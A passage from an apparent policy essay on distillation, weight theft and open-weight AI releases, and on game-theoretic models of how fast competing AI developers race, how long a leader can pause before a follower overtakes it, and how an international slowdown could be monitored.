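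We can convert that guess into a lag in months. If distillation made a follower's research compute go three times as far, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to 3.3-fold and the predicted lag would fall from 20 months to about 10. If it went five times as far, the lag would be 6 months, close to what testers measure. This calculation overstates the benefit of distillation because it applies the saving to all of the follower's research. A model trained by distillation also tends to do worse outside the tests its developer planned for, and developing broad reasoning ability usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts.

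### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, and that distillation was "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) reported the next day that China had dismissed the claims.

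Large-scale distillation almost certainly happened. In February, Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, in Intelligence Community News, notes that the agencies recognise distillation itself as a legitimate research technique. It is not inherently illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service when the aim is to build a competing model.

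The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work replied that it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, since the official's account supports tighter controls and the other gives the developers more credit.

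DeepSeek-R1 is evidence for the second view. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply train on it. DeepSeek first produced a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without any worked examples. But Epoch AI, which has no obvious stake in the dispute, considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how companies with little compute keep up, because leaders have no stronger model to distill. Distillation is probably the followers' largest single advantage, but nobody has shown that it outweighs all their other advantages combined.

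### Theft

Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would get everything an open release provides, and stolen code or notes could also reveal methods. Distillation provides only a model's answers, and the follower still has to train its own model on them. The House committee chairmen who investigated Chinese models this year nevertheless call distilled outputs "stolen intelligence".

There is little public evidence of theft, partly because victims may not notice it or may keep quiet. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files covered AI chips and data-centre software, and such information can help a rival for longer than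 any one model would.

### Why nobody can undo a release

In June 2026 Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer at once because the models ran on servers it controlled. A developer that publishes weights gives up this power, because users run their copies without contacting the developer and nobody has a complete list of who holds one. A court could order Hugging Face to remove a model, but copies already on private machines would still work.

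A company can also adapt its copy of a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes in its joint report with the Select Committee on China. Users can strip out a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of compute. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

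Even if every government agreed to delete a dangerous model, none could prove that it had done so. The weights of GLM-5.3 fit on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector can watch somebody erase one copy but cannot show that no other exists, and an encrypted copy looks like random data. Once a model has spread, governments are mostly limited to monitoring the large computer systems that might run it.

### The case for openness

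Much of what outside researchers can learn about AI without a company's permission depends on open weights. With open weights, they can examine a model's internal calculations, retrain it to see how its behaviour changes, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Customers of a closed model can do none of this unless the developer allows it, and the developer may withdraw the model halfway through a study. Whitfill and colleagues could test how compute affects time horizons only because Meta and Alibaba had published model families in several sizes.

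Openness also lowers prices and limits the power of a few companies. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese. Their low prices put pressure on closed developers. Open models also let a business keep its data on its own machines instead of sending it to a competitor. Independence matters even more to other countries. The American order in June cut off foreign customers from Anthropic's two best models overnight, but it would not have affected a French hospital running an open model on its own servers. If only a handful of companies and one or two governments control the most capable AI, they could also abuse it, and everyone else would have little means to resist.

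Defenders also need access to open models. A security team can run one on confidential code, adapt it to its own network and keep using it during an attack, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. Attackers need only one source for a capable model, so restricting one developer may leave them as strong as before while depriving thousands of defenders of that developer's models. In 2024 a US Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them, because it lacked evidence that they added enough risk beyond what was already available to justify restrictions.

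Most of these benefits don't require the newest model. A researcher can learn a lot from a model that is six months old, and a hospital needs only one that is good enough. The difficult case is the first open release of a model with a dangerous ability, when defenders have had little time to prepare and a mistake can't be undone. But delaying even that release would leave outsiders relying on the companies to study behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. How much weight to give this drawback depends mainly on whether one fears misuse by many people more than control by a few.

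### Restrictions and their costs

Before releasing a model openly, a developer could test it for dangerous abilities, including those a determined user could add by modifying it. For example, before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Such tests take skilled staff and some weeks, which a large company can spare more easily than a university. The developer also needs a standard for deciding whether to release the model. If the standard allows any model that adds little to the risk from existing open models, each release raises the baseline for the next, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

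**Staged release.** A developer could first offer a model through its own service, then give trusted researchers the weights, and publish them only if no serious problems emerged. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four versions from smallest to largest over about nine months. Two recent graduates announced their own version of the largest model before OpenAI had finished, so a stage can't last longer than rivals take to catch up. Waiting costs the developer little, because it still earns money from its service. Alibaba planned a shorter staged release in August 2026, when it put Qwen3.8-Max on sale a week before the weights were due. A three-month stage would give defenders more time, but it would not slow Alibaba's own research.

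To make distillation harder, closed developers can check customers' identities, limit heavy use, share details of suspicious accounts and hide a model's reasoning. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed average fewer than 700 per account, which would be normal for a busy programmer. A filter strict enough to catch such accounts would also block many honest customers. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes the model harder for outsiders to study. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US government's plan will frighten Chinese developers.

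Companies could go further and sell their best models only to selected customers. This would probably work better, but everybody else would go without those models and the developers would lose revenue. Followers would also keep everything they have already collected, so their lag would grow gradually. They could still distil open models.

Companies can strengthen security by limiting who can access the weights, watching for large transfers and keeping sensitive work on separate machines. These measures are useful under almost any policy, including full-speed development, but they slow research by taking up staff time and making work less convenient. When OpenAI tightened security in August, reinforcement learning work on its Astra models fell sharply, though most of the freed compute went to other models. Some of the slowdown is acceptable to a company that wants to slow down anyway.

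**Restraint in publishing capability research.** Researchers could withhold methods that mainly make models more capable, or delay publishing them. Closed companies already do this for commercial reasons, and Anthropic redacted METR's study of its research partly to avoid speeding up others. University researchers who did the same would lose the checking and credit that come with publication, and some safety results would also be withheld because they are hard to separate from capability results. A legal ban would be difficult in the United States, where courts treated computer code as protected speech in disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Withholding methods also wouldn't stop rivals from discovering them independently.

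### What the US government has tried and proposed

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of some advanced closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted all published weights because officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since controlling them would have achieved little. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

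The exemption for open weights meant that a company needed a licence to send a model with unpublished weights to one customer in a restricted country, but not to publish the same model for the whole world. Few companies give away a model that cost billions, so this is less strange than it sounds. Still, it shows that open weights are hard to fit into export law, which is written for sellers who know where their goods are going.

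More recent proposals concern Chinese models that Americans use. In July the administration was considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had examined adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations. Zhipu is already on that list, yet anyone can download its GLM-5.3 model. In November the administration discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, to disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

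The House committees published 12 recommendations on 20 November. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and require records of which models a product contains. These rules could protect American companies from hidden flaws or dependence on a Chinese supplier, but they would do little to slow the spread of capabilities, because a criminal or a foreign developer would ignore them.

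The committees also want an American alternative, and their chairmen asked the president to give US developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If such support produced open models closer to the frontier, it would shorten *L*, the time before outsiders can match a leader that slows down. A government that wanted both pacing and strong American open models would have to choose how far behind the frontier those models should stay.

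### Are Chinese developers closing their models?

Some flagship models moved to closed release in 2026, but there was no general retreat from open weights. On 16 November, Alibaba launched the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max and kept its weights closed, unlike those of earlier flagships, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Three months earlier, Alibaba had promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a model of the same size, and MiniMax had announced an open release in the same week (Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). According to Epoch AI, Alibaba had often kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while publishing most of the others, which makes the change look less dramatic. Z.ai and Moonshot still publish the weights of some of their strongest models.

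Companies also switch easily between open and closed models. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Meta, once the leading American advocate of open models, moved towards closed ones and then said it would eventually offer open versions. Open release attracts users and improves a developer's reputation, but it becomes expensive when other companies can sell access to the same model. Some Chinese developers have responded with licences that require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

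China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but the government has also reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. If it restricted access, foreign users would wait longer for open models near the frontier, but Chinese developers would be no further behind.

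## How open release changes the incentive to race

Published methods and open models help followers catch up, which makes a slowdown harder to sustain. But openness could also reduce the leaders' incentive to race, because a company that shares every discovery immediately gains little by making it first. In the mathematical model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), complete and immediate publication slows competing companies to the pace they would choose together.

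### Two companies with private or published findings

Suppose companies A and B are developing the same dangerous technology at the same pace. Each will be worth $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and the one that wins the market will gain another $200 billion. With even odds of winning, each has an expected value of $200 billion. Either company could finish six months sooner. If only one did, its chance of winning would rise to 61%, but the risk of a catastrophe that destroys both companies would rise by five percentage points. The 61% comes from Gan's formula, and the other figures are invented.

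| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Only A speeds up, with private findings | $211 billion | $169 billion |
| Both speed up | $180 billion | $180 billion |
| A speeds up and publishes at once | $180 billion | $180 billion |

If A can keep its findings private, it gains $11 billion by speeding up, while B loses $31 billion. B then does better by speeding up too, and both end up with less than they started with. If A has to publish at once, B can use the findings to advance just as fast. A gets no lead and the risk rises as if both had sped up, so A would lose $20 billion by speeding up.

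### How the model works

Gan models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Safety research always gets 5% and the rest serves customers, so companies do not choose directly between capability and safety research. Slowing down can still make AI safer, because safety researchers learn more before each new capability arrives.

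The danger at any moment is (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*), where *h* is the danger of having a model at the current level of capability, *k* is the danger of each further step, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also exposes the world to *h* for longer.

Each company wants to maximise its expected value, which depends on the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, how soon the company finishes and how likely it is to win the prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

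Gan then calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger for a company to accept the delay. Danger adds up over the period to a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). With *N* competing companies, a month's delay must reduce *H* by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value.

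With three companies, *r* at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the threshold is 0.0825. The prize accounts for 0.075 of this, another 0.005 comes from each company ignoring its rivals' losses in a catastrophe, and the last 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience. If all three companies are under a common rule, the threshold is only 0.0025, because a shared delay does not change who wins and the rule reflects everyone's losses.

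Proposition 3 in the paper shows that immediate publication lowers the threshold to the same 0.0025. All companies work from one shared frontier, so none can win the prize by doing more research. Each company still bears only its own share of any catastrophe, but it now receives only the same share of the benefits of its research, so the speed that is best for one company is best for all of them.

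| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule, or with all findings published at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

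Companies race harder when there are more of them, for two reasons. Each has more rivals to take the prize from, and each takes into account a smaller share of the total danger. The second reason depends on the assumption that the total danger at a given speed is the same for any number of companies. If each new company adds its own danger instead, each company may do less research once there are more than three, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one company to five.

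These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research and sets κ to produce that result, so the model does not show that companies would race this fast. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the companies choose to spend half, because impatience and indifference to rivals' losses already push them above that share.

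The 0.06% is also less extreme than it looks, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After 69 months a company has about 2,900 times its original compute, and 0.06% of that is more than it started with. But investors might not fund such growth if the companies had stopped competing for the prize. The model also leaves out income from customers. If it were included, a company might leave costly research to its rivals and wait for them to publish, which would slow progress even more.

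### When mainly the followers publish

Gan notes that companies release their work late and keep some of their research private, and that foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can read whatever is published. In 2026 the largest departure from complete and immediate publication is that the leading companies publish neither their best models nor most of their methods.

Developers with a large lead have little reason to publish their best models. In the economic model in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a firm may benefit from publishing a model that is only slightly better than the open alternatives, but a larger lead favours keeping it closed. Data in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) fit this prediction, since developers of better-performing models keep more components closed. Meta used both approaches in October, releasing Muse Wonder, its first frontier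 model, as a closed product and publishing the weights of Muse Spark Open three days later (Patience, *Edition 15*, 2026).

When only some companies publish their research, most of the reward for being first remains. Anthropic and OpenAI can read Moonshot's papers without revealing anything in return, and neither company learns from those papers what the other has discovered. If followers need six months to reconstruct a leader's discovery, the leader has six months to win customers.

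Open models could still slow the race by making the prize smaller. If π fell from one half to one quarter, the three companies in the model would use 8% of their compute for capability research instead of 50%. Halving the importance of a head start has about the same effect. But open models and published methods also help new companies approach the frontier, and adding a fourth competitor raises the research share to 95%. The net effect depends on how much income the leaders lose to open models and whether those models create serious new rivals.

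### Prices, revenue and investment

Open models have probably lowered the prices of cheaper closed models. On 30 July, two weeks after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model for low-cost uses, by 80%. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost. Business customers told a conference that open models and cheaper closed ones were helping them control costs, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*. In a July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei agreed that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses.

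The leaders also put pressure on each other. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that, at a given level of performance, prices had fallen slightly faster for closed models than for open ones. One sudden price drop among closed models had no counterpart among open ones. This suggests that the drop came from competition rather than cheaper technology, but it doesn't show who the competitor was.

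Lower prices have not reduced the leaders' total business. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares weekly use on the OpenRouter marketplace:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
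| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies lost most of their share in six months, but customers used almost 40 times as many tokens from their models as in January 2025. Their share of spending is also much higher than their 23% share of tokens. At average mid-2025 prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, the four companies would receive about 70% of the money, though prices have since changed. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so open models have probably gained less elsewhere.

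Anthropic's figures suggest that other closed companies are more serious rivals to it than open models are. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth mainly to Anthropic's models being weaker in practice while OpenAI's Astra was impressing customers. Anthropic has still committed to roughly $800 billion of compute.

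There is no sign that open models have reduced the expected rewards of frontier AI enough to stop companies racing for them. After DeepSeek released R1 and reported unusually low training costs, investors expected cheap open models to reduce spending on chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January 2025. Yet Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga attributes this partly to the growth in use that followed lower prices. Large data-centre operators were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), though investment might have grown even faster without open models.

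Kimi K3, which was much less of a bargain, hurt other Chinese developers most. Between 15 and 17 July, Zhipu's shares fell 35% and MiniMax's 17%, while Nvidia's fell less than 5%. Taboga interprets this as a reaction to another credible supplier arriving near the frontier, though company results and renewed conflict between the United States and Iran also moved markets that week. In Gan's model, another competitor makes everyone race harder.

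Competition also gives companies a reason to replace their models quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used OpenRouter data to track 62 frontier models. The typical model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and newer models from other companies took four-fifths of what it lost. At the average rate of decline, a company that delayed a replacement by six weeks would lose about a third of the old model's remaining share. These losses come from closed and open rivals together, so they do not measure how much open models add to the pressure.

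Rivals' effect on release dates is easier to show than their effect on development. Eight days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a leading index. Such a model takes far longer than eight days to develop, so at most Anthropic brought its release forward. Taboga mentions speculation that American companies hold finished models in reserve to respond to rival releases, but finds no public evidence of it. Anthropic's filing is better evidence of pressure on development. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it.

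Open models seem to have lowered the prices leading developers can charge for their cheaper services without making the race to the frontier less attractive. They may have intensified the race, but nobody has separated their effect from the effect of competition among those developers.

### Capability findings, safety work and compute audits

Proposition 3 applies only to the publication of capability findings, and only if every competing company publishes all of them immediately. A law could require this, but a company that secretly withheld one important method would get ahead, so the law would need strict enforcement. Gan also considers only the danger that AI escapes its developers' control. In practice, immediate publication would also help criminals, hostile governments and foreign rivals. In the model, a common speed limit produces the same slow pace without requiring companies to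 publish their findings.

Publishing safety work, as in the AI Futures Project's proposal for a published safety allocation, has a different effect. It can make every company's safety research more productive, but the first company to develop a new capability still wins the prize. Gan does not model this directly, but calculates what happens if safety research becomes 25% more productive. The risk would fall from 75% to 63% if companies kept their old speed. Instead they speed up, raising their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Safety publication is still worthwhile in this example, though faster development cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

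Auditing how a company uses its compute does not make its discoveries public or change the reward for arriving first, so Gan expects the audits under the White House Accord to leave the speed of the race unchanged, although they could improve safety. Audits are more useful for pacing when companies must obey a speed limit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. According to Gan's summary, the paper shows that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. A confidential audit could reveal these capabilities without helping followers.

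## How long a leader can slow down before it is overtaken

If they had no foreign rival, three companies under a common rule would choose to use only 0.06% of their compute for capability research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a rival that ignores the rule and calculates that the rival would overtake the three companies after about 13.6 months. How much a country can slow down alone depends mainly on how fast its rival could advance without anyone to copy.

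### How a follower keeps up

In Gan's model, a follower does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by learning from the leader's work. Copying helps less as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the leader is 4 months ahead and normally moves at speed 1, meaning one month of frontier progress per month. The follower's own research moves it at 0.6, and closing 10% of the gap each month adds 0.4. Its total speed is also 1, so the gap stays at 4 months.

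If the leader slows to 0.8, the follower at first continues at 1, so the gap shrinks. The follower then has less to copy and slows down too. The gap settles at 2, where copying adds only 0.2 and the follower also moves at 0.8.

At 0.5, the leader advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, and the follower catches up after about 16 months. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after about five months.

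The gap between the leader and the follower moves towards (*v* − *a*)/δ, where *v* is the leader's speed, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month. A leader keeps its lead indefinitely if *v* is at least *a*. If it stops, it keeps its lead for ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months, where *G* is the gap when it stops.

That second formula gives a catch-up time of 5.1 months here, which is longer than the calendar lag of 4 months. This is because the follower covers the last stretch almost entirely through its own research, so it advances more slowly than when it had more to copy.

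Two followers with the same lag can pose very different threats. Suppose one does its own research at 0.2 of the leader's full speed and closes 20% of the gap each month, while another does its own at 0.9 and closes 2.5%. Both stay 4 months behind a leader at full speed, so an observer could not distinguish them by benchmark scores alone. But if the leader stopped, the first would take eight months to catch up and the second only a little over four. To avoid being overtaken, the leader could slow to 0.2 indefinitely against the first but would have to stay at 0.9 against the second.

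The next table shows when the leader and the original follower each reach a capability that the leader would reach in 12 months at full speed. It assumes that the leader stays at its chosen speed even after the follower passes it.

| Leader's speed | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Delay before anyone has the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 12 | Month 16 | None |
| 0.8 | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |
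| 0.6 | Month 20 | Month 21 | 8 months |
| 0.5 | Month 24 | Month 23 | 11 months |
| Stopped | Never | Month 25 | 13 months |

With *L* fixed at 4 months, the formula min(*D*, *L*) would limit the delay to four months. The delays here can be longer because *L* grows when the follower has less to copy, but the leader loses its lead in the two longest. Even the mild slowdown to 0.8 reduces the catch-up time from 5.1 months towards 2.9, so a leader that later had to stop in an emergency would have less time before the follower caught up.

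### Results from the full model

Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI systems that speed up research. It starts with a follower six months behind and a catch-up time of 12 months, both taken from the AI Futures Project. To match these figures, the follower has to close 10.6% of the gap each month and get 81% of its initial progress from copying.

The six-month lag matches most measurements of open models, but nobody has measured the catch-up time, and the 81% depends on it. In the model, the follower also does only about as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. Chinese developers probably do more. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would do its own research at about a third of the leader's speed. In Gan's variants with a six-month lag, the catch-up time is 9.1 months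 for a follower at 27% of the leader's speed and 7.6 months at 42%. A catch-up time of eight or nine months therefore seems a better guess than twelve.

With the original figures, a leader that stops for 12 months but continues its safety research lowers the risk of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. Like the figures in Gan's model of competing companies, these percentages are illustrative.

A leader could slow down and still keep its lead with as little as 0.86% of its compute in capability research. But it would then be developing AI for years alongside an unrestrained follower whose models could also cause a catastrophe. At about that share, the global risk of catastrophe is still 72%, mostly from the follower. The risk falls to 57% if the leader puts 2.5% of its compute into capability research, and to 41% if it puts 5% into capabilities and 25% into safety, the split the AI Futures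 Project proposed in August.

Two other measures make the leader's own development safer in the model but raise global risk when a rival is racing the leader. A ceiling on risk raises global risk from 80% to 97%, and a rule that only older models may do AI research raises it from 80% to 87%. Both slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

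That result depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example by building strong defences, so anything that delays the leader appears to add risk. If the danger from the follower instead continues until it finishes too, the risk is 99% in a race, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the older-models rule, so neither measure is worse than racing.

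### Does slowing American companies slow China too?

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. It also sees limits within the United States as a possible first step towards international ones. President Trump disagrees and has ruled out a slowdown because he believes it would let China catch up quickly, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

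In the worked case both are partly right, because the follower also slows down, but by less than the leader. When the leader slows to 0.8, it arrives three months late and the follower about two months late. At 0.6, the leader is eight months late and the follower nearly five, so the lead at arrival shrinks from four months to less than one.

The first claim is strongest if Chinese developers advance mainly by copying, which is only partly true. The benefit would also take time to appear because followers learn from released models. If American companies slowed their research but kept releasing models they had already finished, Chinese companies would have new models to learn from for months.

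The model also sets the path of the follower's research effort in advance, but a real government could respond to a slowdown by pooling its companies' chips or spending more on training. Chinese developers could also use existing open models as research agents, which would speed up their research without further help from American developers.

*America First*, an essay from August, suggests that the threat of being overtaken may be smaller than it looks. It describes the United States as the only country able to produce a frontier model, and asks whether the country could therefore control the pace of AI development alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China's strategy is to stay one or two years behind on models and win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner. A government with that strategy might not try to overtake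 the leader in models. But Chinese models already trail by much less than a year, and the strategy could change if the leader visibly stopped.

A country can also gain time by slowing its rival. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Better security at American companies would slow copying, while export controls would mainly slow the follower's research.

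American companies could probably slow down noticeably for several months without losing their lead. But the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would require either a much slower follower or China's agreement.

### A rival state and scattered users of open models

Most people who download open models do no frontier research, so their *a* in the model is close to zero. If the leader stops, they keep getting closer but never pass it. They can still misuse whatever capability reaches them, and no government can negotiate with them as a group or inspect all their computers.

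A rival state has the chips and researchers to continue past the point where the leader stopped. But it has a government that can sign an agreement, and large data centres that inspectors can visit.

The two problems overlap because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. If China joined a slowdown, it would have to limit Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, and users elsewhere would then have fewer new capabilities to download. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists how to treat open-source models among the questions the two governments need to address in talks.

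### What slowing down together requires

In Gan's model, an agreement to pause together adds little in the first year. A joint 12-month pause lowers the risk of a catastrophe to 27%, compared with 29% when the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can continue for longer. After 24 months, it lowers the risk to 7%, whereas a leader pausing alone would lose its lead after 12 months. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. If it does not, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

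Each country would still gain by advancing secretly while the other kept its promise. The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes terms meant to prevent such cheating. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres. Developers train only in audited clusters, and each country opens its research to the other.

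Inspectors can check a declaration against chip production, imports and electricity use. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work beside company staff, question them and examine the hardware. They could also direct AI agents to search a company's records for violations. The article argues that these measures would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run.

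This seems right for sites that inspectors know about, but undeclared sites are harder to monitor. In Gan's model, the follower reaches the stopped leader in 12 months even though its own research amounts to only 1.7% of the leader's compute, because it can copy from existing models. If that is even roughly correct, a country could break out of an agreement with a small hidden stock of chips. The agreement would need a strict limit on undeclared capacity, and inspectors would need the right to visit suspicious undeclared sites, including military ones.

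Inspectors also have to find a violation early enough for the other country to respond, which in Gan's model means resuming development before the cheater catches up. They have as long as the cheater needs to catch up, minus the time the other country needs to restart. If catching up takes 12 months and the other country needs two to reassemble its research teams and training runs, inspectors have ten months to find the violation.

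The threat to resume also has to be believable. If racing meant an 80% risk of catastrophe, a government might prefer to stay paused even after catching its rival cheating, so the rival could cheat without fear of retaliation. In Gan's most dangerous scenario, resuming becomes the better choice only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

### Why growing compute shortens an agreement's life

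Companies would keep buying chips during a pause because they need them to serve customers. A secret programme that started later in the pause would therefore have more chips and need less time to catch up with the stopped leader. If compute doubles every six months, a programme started at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, one started after a year would need 8.6 months, and one started after two years would need 5.7 months, even though neither side would have visibly advanced in the meantime.

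The less time a leader can slow down before it is overtaken, the more monitoring an agreement needs. In Gan's example, which uses invented payoffs, a country gets 2.5 if both sides cooperate, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if the two race. If a country is caught cheating in time, the two go back to racing and it gets 1. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for cooperating.

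To keep that chance at 32% as the time shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, so they would no longer agree to pay for it. The table shows how changing one input affects this limit.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
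| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

The exact month figures are unreliable because they depend on guessed values for cooperating, cheating and racing. Gan also treats even a temporary lead as decisive. In the calibrated model, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the stopped leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. If only finishing first counted, the follower would gain nothing by cheating.

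The more reliable general point is that a long pause gets harder to police if the stock of chips keeps growing. In the same model, a freeze on total compute would keep the catch-up time constant, but customers would have less computing power and chipmakers would lose sales. A five-year pause like the one in Plan A would need such a freeze, much cheaper monitoring or some other safeguard.

A large lead gives the leader more time to respond to cheating on an agreement, but if the leader would probably win a race, the follower has less to gain from cooperating. When the leader's expected share of control after a race rises from 50% to 55%, the limit in the example falls from 18.9 months to 10.8. Anthropic expects a large American lead to help efforts to work with Chinese experts on AI safety, but Gan's model supports only part of that argument.

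### What the United States and China have agreed so far

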